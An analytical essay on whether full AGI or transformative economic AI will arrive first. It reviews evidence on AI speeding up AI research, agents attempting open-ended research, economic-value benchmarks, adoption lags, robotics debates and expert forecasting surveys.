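In May 2026, METR (2026) published an outside review of the research section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

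Later that year METR tried to measure the acceleration directly, in a study described in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. Anthropic had reported in September that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with these figures.

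METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. On a simple reading, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That can be consistent with METR's estimate, because in the ten-week example, researchers who worked 12 times faster would finish projects only 2.2 times as fast.

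This is the best evidence so far that AI well short of full AGI can speed up AI research, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic could censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The estimate covers only one company.

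### Agents given a whole research question

AI needs less ability to assist a researcher than to replace one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested replacement by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers knew the questions well enough to judge the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for.

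Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for experiments, and open web access. The original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, needing help with only one software bug. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

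The agents failed at deciding what to do next. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests that could not show whether the ideas worked. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

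When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures recurred. But two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and companies have since released stronger models. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued publicly that change will be slow, but also Toner and Newman, whose views differ from theirs. It published the reviews so that others could judge for themselves.

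Some AI-written papers have done better. In 2025, one of three submissions from a system built by the company Sakana passed the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Another company, Intology, reported an acceptance at a major language-processing conference. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

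It is uncertain how much this weakness matters to an AI company. Agents have already beaten experts at narrow tasks with a measurable score, such as training a small language model efficiently. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies consists of such tasks and how much requires open-ended research. If most of the work can be scored, AI may keep speeding up the field even if it never writes a good paper on its own.

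### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

A faster pace could be a single gain, or it could feed on itself as each model helps to build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues call AI progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibrated model, this requires

r × e × c > 1.

The term r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The term c is how much AI's abilities grow as algorithms improve, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which makes c about 6.5 in the model's logarithmic units. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more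 point on the index. Given these values of r and c, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

There is almost no direct evidence about e, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because people overrate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research.

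A loop below the threshold can still add substantially to the gains from research. At 9% a point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. In the model, a permanent 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise the efficiency of algorithms by about 2.3% (1/(1 − 0.56)) instead of 1%. METR's finding of nearly doubled progress is therefore compatible with a loop that isn't self-sustaining.

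The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and the gain per point for the latest models may be well above it. If the last four of the 16 points had raised researchers' speed from two to four times normal, the gain over those four points would have been 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe e has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

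This acceleration might soon run out, however. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation, training would become only twice as efficient. Also, some algorithmic improvements work only with very large amounts of computation, so automated researchers might find ideas that their company lacked the chips to use.

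Cunningham and colleagues, like Narayanan, think that in the near term progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities that a computer can check than in broad ones. That would give transformative AI more time to arrive before full AGI. But a narrow system could discover something that improves AI's abilities across the board, such as a way for models to learn from a few examples while they work. The gap between AI's best and worst abilities might then close quickly.

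### Mathematics and an enzyme

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is the field where physical experiments are least likely to slow research by AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

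A Lean proof shows that the argument is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result is interesting. Reading hundreds of manuscripts could take them far longer than the model took to write them, so checking may become the slow step in mathematics, as code review did at Anthropic. The economic benefits may take longer still, since most new theorems have no immediate use.

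AI's contribution to a recent result in biology is harder to determine. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude built on those findings, the case is evidence that AI can help finish a project, but much weaker evidence that it could have carried out a whole project. Estimating how much time Claude saved would require knowing what work the group had left.

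### Erdil's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that automated AI research was an unlikely source of acceleration. He thought a researcher's job was as messy as other remote work and not much easier to automate, and that a shortage of experiments and real-world data would soon limit what extra thinking could achieve. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

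He found it quite plausible that an economy full of AI would produce a broader acceleration by reinvesting its extra output in chips, power stations and data. This acceleration could not begin until AI had automated much of the economy, and he expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years.

If Erdil is right, AI must be able to do a large part of the economy's work, not just AI research, to be transformative. Both transformative AI and full AGI would then come later than most AI researchers expect. But transformative AI would probably still come first or at about the same time, because he expects the economy to be changing rapidly already when AI's final improvements arrive.

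Recent evidence supports part of Erdil's argument. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at the messy, open-ended decisions he had in mind. But he also expected that progress in algorithms would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that using AI in research accounts for most of a near-doubling at Anthropic, that prediction looks too strong. AI can evidently save researchers a lot of time before it can do their whole job. A near-doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration he thought unlikely, though, and he described his own arguments on this point as not very strong.

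His view also leaves out an intermediate case. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the whole economy to be slower than feedback through software, but they point out that a version of it already operates within single companies. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. An AI company can therefore relieve some of the shortages Erdil describes even while most of the economy doesn't change. Local opposition to data centres, electricity supply and investors' patience all limit how far this can go.

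### Research as a sufficient task set

The speed-ups measured so far would not transform the economy by themselves. If AI doubled the pace of research in every field and economic growth doubled as a result, growth would rise from 2.8% to 5.6% a year, and the economy would double every 13 years instead of every 25. For growth to reach 32% in the same way, research would have to be more than eleven times as fast as it is today, including research that depends on clinical trials, field tests and new machinery. METR's estimate covers a single field, which has unusually few physical steps.

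Automating research could still be enough for transformative AI if AI came to do nearly all of it, as Karnofsky's PASTA would, or if faster AI research quickly led to capable robots. The case for either rests on extrapolation. AI is strong at the engineering side of research and at tasks a computer can score, but people still choose the questions, recognise dead ends and decide which results matter.

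If AI gains those skills only along with the last few general abilities it lacks, automated research and full AGI will arrive close together, and the transformation will probably come after AGI because adoption takes time. If developers can train research judgement separately, AI could automate science while remaining poor at much else. One sign of this would be agents that earn acceptances in tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues but still fail at ordinary office work. The same tests in chemistry or medicine would be more informative, since an agent there would also have to decide which experiments were worth months of laboratory time.

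## How fast AI capability changes the economy

Even if AI automated most research, the economy would change only once people used the results. If this adoption lag is long enough, full AGI will arrive before AI transforms the economy. The lag is difficult to measure because it is hard to tell when AI became able to do a kind of work and when output changed as a result.

### When AI could do the work

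OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt so far to measure AI's ability to do paid work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

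The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%, with 49.8% clear wins and about 29% losses. By this measure, AI passed parity with experienced professionals in late 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports a later score of 84.9%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did the tasks more than 11 times as fast as the experts, at under 1% of the cost. If these results held for all remote work, GPT-5.2 would be what Cotra calls a virtual professional.

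Yet the economic effects stayed muted, which Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes to the test's clean, closed-ended tasks. Its author gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. One agent built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of the copy's predictions were wrong. Another wrote an article, but after giving it about forty comments, he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. A third copied an article into a publishing system and made up the footnotes. He also expects people to move on to whatever AI still does badly. For instance, if AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, the staff would contribute by asking good follow-ups during the recording.

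GDPval leaves out most of this difficulty. Each task comes with all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The 11-fold speed figure also leaves out the time spent checking results. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking each result, accepts 71% of them and does each of the others personally in seven hours. The average task then takes about three hours, so the expert works 2.3 times as fast rather than 11 times.

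*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, a harder test made up of real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the index. Poor software may have held the agents back on the index, which consists mostly of multimedia work. But the gap suggests that much of what looks like slow adoption is actually a lack of ability. The adoption lag began in late 2025 if measured from parity on GDPval, but had not begun by early 2026 if measured from success at whole freelance projects.

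### From code to software that people use

Programmers took up AI early, and their tools record what they do, so software offers the best evidence on how AI's ability turns into output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

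The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase, but not all of the rise came from AI. To account for company-wide trends, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, most of which came gradually as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

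Developers gained about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only about 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that old systems slow adoption, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case, so a typical firm would probably gain less.

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effects of AI coding tools beyond this stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Because many developers use AI privately, the study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than with a current developer who appeared not to use AI. The table shows the combined effect of tools that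 complete code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks across the economy. Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that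 companies build for internal use, which could be where much of the benefit goes.

At an earlier stage of adoption, output gains were also small relative to AI use. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised programmers' quarterly output of online code by 3.6%.

### Firms, revenue and jobs

Most American firms do not yet report using AI. Between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 18% around the start of that period, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Individuals report more use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of respondents used generative AI for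 work in November 2025.

Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The survey used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Firms' plans reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* imply that adoption, as measured by the new question, will rise from 18% to 22% within six months. If adoption then followed an S-shaped curve at that pace, it would take about five more years to reach 80% of firms. That 80% would include firms that used AI only to draft advertisements.

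Using AI doesn't guarantee profit. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, only about 39% of respondents reported any effect on their company's earnings before interest and tax. This is weak evidence that AI has no effect on output, because companies may be paying for reorganisation now and benefiting later, or they may be passing the gains to customers because of competition.

AI developers' revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. That is about 0.02% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Revenue understates AI's value to customers who would have paid more, but it can overstate the value when customers are paying for experiments that come to nothing.

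Studies have found different effects of AI on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours. Both findings can be right, since the Danish data cover all ages and end before coding agents became common. Firms may also hire fewer beginners before they change anything for existing staff. Fewer jobs for beginners would not by itself show that output had grown.

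None of this is visible in total economic growth. The International Monetary Fund puts recent world growth at a little over 3% a year, about a tenth of the 32% threshold for transformative AI. At 32% growth, the world would add about $32 trillion of output in a year, roughly 1,600 times OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025.

### Electricity and computers

Earlier technologies took decades to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David noted in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* that central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, around 40 years after the first stations opened, and David attributed about half of that rise to the spread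 of motors.

Computers took less time but followed a similar course. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, about 25 years after the microprocessor, and slowed again about a decade later.

These figures overstate the lag that matters for whether transformative AI arrives before full AGI. They count from when a technology first went on sale, so they include the years people spent improving it while it was still expensive and crude. The relevant lag starts only when AI is good and cheap enough for the work. Counted the same way as the earlier technologies, AI's lag might start with ChatGPT in 2022, and within three years around two-fifths of American adults in Allen's figures were using generative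 AI for work. But factory owners took so long because they had to rebuild, and people can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything.

### AI that does the work of adoption

Unlike electric motors, AI might do much of the work of its own adoption. Suppose adoption takes ten years, with six spent on planning, software and training, and four on construction and permits. If AI made the first part ten times faster, adoption would take 4.6 years. If AI mastered enough tasks to transform the economy six years before reaching full AGI, the transformation would then come 1.4 years before full AGI instead of four years after it.

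He and his colleagues observed a small version of this. As developers wrote more code with AI, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company responded mostly by giving reviews to AI, which relieved part of the bottleneck within months. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, so quality didn't visibly collapse. However, that measure would miss code that works now but proves hard to maintain.

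This case was easy because a company can let software review software whenever it likes. A hospital or an airline usually needs a regulator's permission to do anything similar. Better planning by AI would not by itself shorten the four years of construction and permits in the example.

### Robots, repairs and unwritten knowledge

The need for physical work slows the change. Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated by how much in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, which focuses on her milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. Cotra forecasts that it will take ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years and he puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%.

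Lee bases his case on how slowly useful robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Humanoid robots also have worse hands than people and need frequent repairs. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or more affordable robots to work.

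Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies, in which case better AI would quickly make existing designs useful. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production annually, they would need about 13 years to build 100 million, or about nine if they tripled it annually. So even if Cotra is right about the brains, building the bodies could take most of her ten years. She also allows that superintelligent AI might instead invent tiny self-replicating machines.

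Lee's other concern is knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on, since nobody may find it worthwhile to train AI on each supplier's unwritten methods.

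AI could transform the economy even if it still needed people. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries parts or makes repairs. If machines did 99% of the work and people could move to wherever the remaining 1% was needed, the same workforce could in principle support up to 100 times as much output. His objections therefore count more against self-sufficient AI than against rapid growth, but the years needed to build the machines would still add to the adoption lag.

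### What happens with stronger AI

Almost all the workplace evidence comes from AI that people direct and check. Demirer and colleagues measured how output depends on the human effort that follows AI's work, and they say the constraint could loosen if AI took over later stages too. A system that wrote, tested, released and marketed a product by itself would not necessarily face the same limit. The data from He and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with the tools, because both changed over the same months.

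We also can't tell from test scores when a stronger model becomes more useful. GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval (2026). At that gap, judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's only about 44% of the time, even though Astra does better on several other tests. Astra took about half as many steps per task, so it may simply have done less work.

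One would expect growth of 3% today whether AI were going to transform the economy in 2035 or never. Projects like those in the Remote Labor Index could provide a cleaner measurement of the lag between AI capability and economic change, because real clients paid an average of about $600 for each. If AI learned to do most of these projects and clients switched to it within a year, the lag for simple remote work would be short. If clients were still hiring people five years later, it would be hard to attribute the delay to a lack of AI capability.

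## What forecasts say about the order

Because the lag is so hard to measure, any view about the order depends partly on judgement. Respondents to the surveys described here forecast when AI will reach milestones that are weaker than full AGI or defined differently, and in a few surveys they also forecast what would happen to the economy afterwards. None of the surveys includes a question about full AGI, or about whether AGI or transformative AI will come first.

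### What each date refers to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, whose panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if professionals improve by using newer AI.

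This definition is close to full AGI in breadth because it covers every occupation of that kind. But an AI could meet it and still perform worse than the top tenth of professionals, fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and be bad at anything nobody gets paid for. A footnote gives a different wording, a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording is closer to full AGI, but the institute's published medians use the longer definition.

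Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the group's 2023 survey, which asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than full AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than workers, but it doesn't explicitly require them to beat the best worker.

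AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the results of a newer survey. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of invited researchers responded. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

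The forecasting site Metaculus has two AGI questions, and each lists tests that a single system must pass. The one on "weakly general" AI includes a Turing test, school mathematics and an old video game. The one on the first "general AI system" includes a longer Turing test, exam and programming questions, and assembling a model car. Neither compares AI with the best human at any task, so a system could pass every test and still be far from full AGI.

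| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Site users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | Site users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts: every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
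| AI Impacts: every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The AI Futures Project's top-expert standard, TED-AI, is closer to full AGI than any of these. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, reports that the project's Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which they published with Halstead that April, puts the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. But to compare forecasters, FutureSearch uses a looser definition of AGI, that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans, and it admits that this is a stretch for some of them.

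The later dates in the table may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, with more than seven months of the year left. This is a reason to doubt that 2050 is too early, though one fast-moving benchmark doesn't show by how many years the panel is wrong about AGI.

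### Every task or every occupation

The combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. The date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between AGI in 2047 and the automation of all labour are not an adoption lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mistakenly describes the automation of all labour as requiring economic deployment. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether the respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

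A likelier explanation is a framing effect, in which people answer differently depending on how a question presents the same thing. One group of 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks, and another of 774 answered the one about occupations. The second group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have made its dates earlier. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, which was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

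The occupation question makes people think about the hardest case, which helps when estimating full AGI. But the hardest job they think of may be hard because it needs manual skill, so 2116 isn't a good estimate for full AGI either.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Some researchers gave the probability of machine intelligence by fixed years, and their answers put even odds at 2057, 34 years away. Others gave the year in which it would reach fixed probabilities, and their answers put even odds at 2040, 17 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single median. It pools the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

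If wording alone can move a forecast by decades, comparing a date for AGI from one survey with a date for transformative AI from another can't show which will come first. Most of the gaps between the two considered so far are under ten years, so different wording could explain them.

### A show of hands

People may also answer a different question from the one they are asked. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel she joined with several venture capitalists and technologists at DealBook, a New York business conference. The moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI "that can do everything humans can do", was more likely than not by 2030, and about seven of the ten panelists raised their hands. Later he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight of the ten expected it to create more.

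Cotra was in neither majority. If seven of the other nine panelists gave the first answer and eight gave the second, at least six gave both.

The two answers can be consistent. If AGI arrived in 2030, it would have only about half of the ten-year period to affect employment. If firms were slow to adopt it, or if it was too expensive to run widely, building data centres and reorganising companies might create more jobs than AI had destroyed by the end of the period. Someone who held this view would expect full AGI to come well before transformative AI.

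According to Cotra, the panelists didn't defend themselves this way. When she asked about the tension, they quickly backed off and asked what AGI really means. They said that we kind of already have it and that people keep moving the goalposts. So when they answered the first question, they probably had in mind something much weaker than the moderator's definition. This is Cotra's recollection of people she disagreed with, but their explanation is a common view. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

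The panel is therefore poor evidence that investors and technologists expect full AGI before its economic effects. Putting the definition next to the question can reduce the problem, but respondents may still have a weaker system in mind. Researchers can check this by asking them afterwards what the AI they imagined could not do.

### Growth after very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what would follow. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average and had to explain their forecasts.

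Participants forecast how the American economy would develop, and then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and finishes years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it can perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do, but participants could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use.

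The table gives each group's median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is currently about 62%.

| Group | Growth per year, 2045–2049: overall forecast | Growth per year, 2045–2049: rapid scenario | Labour force participation in 2050: rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
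| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The median economist expects growth of about a ninth of the transformative rate of 32%, even 15 to 20 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. The median economist also sees a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7%. On average, the economists give the rapid scenario a 14% probability. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth is that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

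If full AGI arrived in or soon after the rapid scenario and the economists were right, it would come decades before tenfold faster growth, which might never happen. But that scenario differs from full AGI because it leaves out some tasks, which could limit growth, and includes capable robots, which full AGI doesn't require. Full AGI by itself might therefore raise growth by more or less than the scenario would.

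The medians also don't show that some people expect explosive growth. Assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts' combined forecasts give at least a 10% chance of annual growth of 10% or more. Karger and colleagues cut these distributions off at 10%, so they don't show how much of that probability is on growth of 32% or more. One superforecaster, the blogger Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance that it would be below 11% and a 10% chance that it would be above 85%.

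Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Cotra attributes the disagreement to each side relying on a different stretch of history. People who expect slow change point out that growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, television and computers spread. People who expect fast change look back thousands of years and see growth speeding up. Those who expect slow change think people always expect the latest invention to change everything. Those who expect fast change think the other side assumes there will be bottlenecks without asking whether those would stop growth at 2% or at 1,000%. Because each side can explain away the other's view, neither has much reason to change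 its mind until growth itself changes.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed a similar question about technological progress instead of growth. The median answers were a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance 30 years after. If the logarithm of the delay is symmetrically distributed, the median delay is √(2 × 30), or about eight years. That is long enough for AGI to come first in many of the cases considered earlier. But the question covered only the period after machines could do every task, so the answers are little evidence of whether weaker AI might speed up technology before then.

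### Why two medians do not settle the order

Suppose that one careful forecaster gave a median date for full AGI and another for transformative AI, using the definitions here. The order could still be unclear. Take three possible futures:

| Probability | Full AGI | Transformative AI | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2030 | 2032 | Full AGI, by two years |
| 20% | 2045 | 2040 | Transformative AI, by five years |
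| 40% | 2060 | 2062 | Full AGI, by two years |

The median date is the first by which the probability reaches 50%. It is 2040 for transformative AI and 2045 for full AGI. But transformative AI comes first only in the middle future, which has a probability of 20%. Both medians come from that future, and the other two futures don't affect the comparison.

To find the order, the forecaster has to compare the two dates within each possible future. Here transformative AI comes two years after full AGI in 80% of futures, so the median gap is two years, with full AGI first. Comparing the two median dates gives the opposite order.

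Separate forecasts can still set limits. For any year t,

P(transformative AI first) ≥ P(transformative AI by t) − P(full AGI by t).

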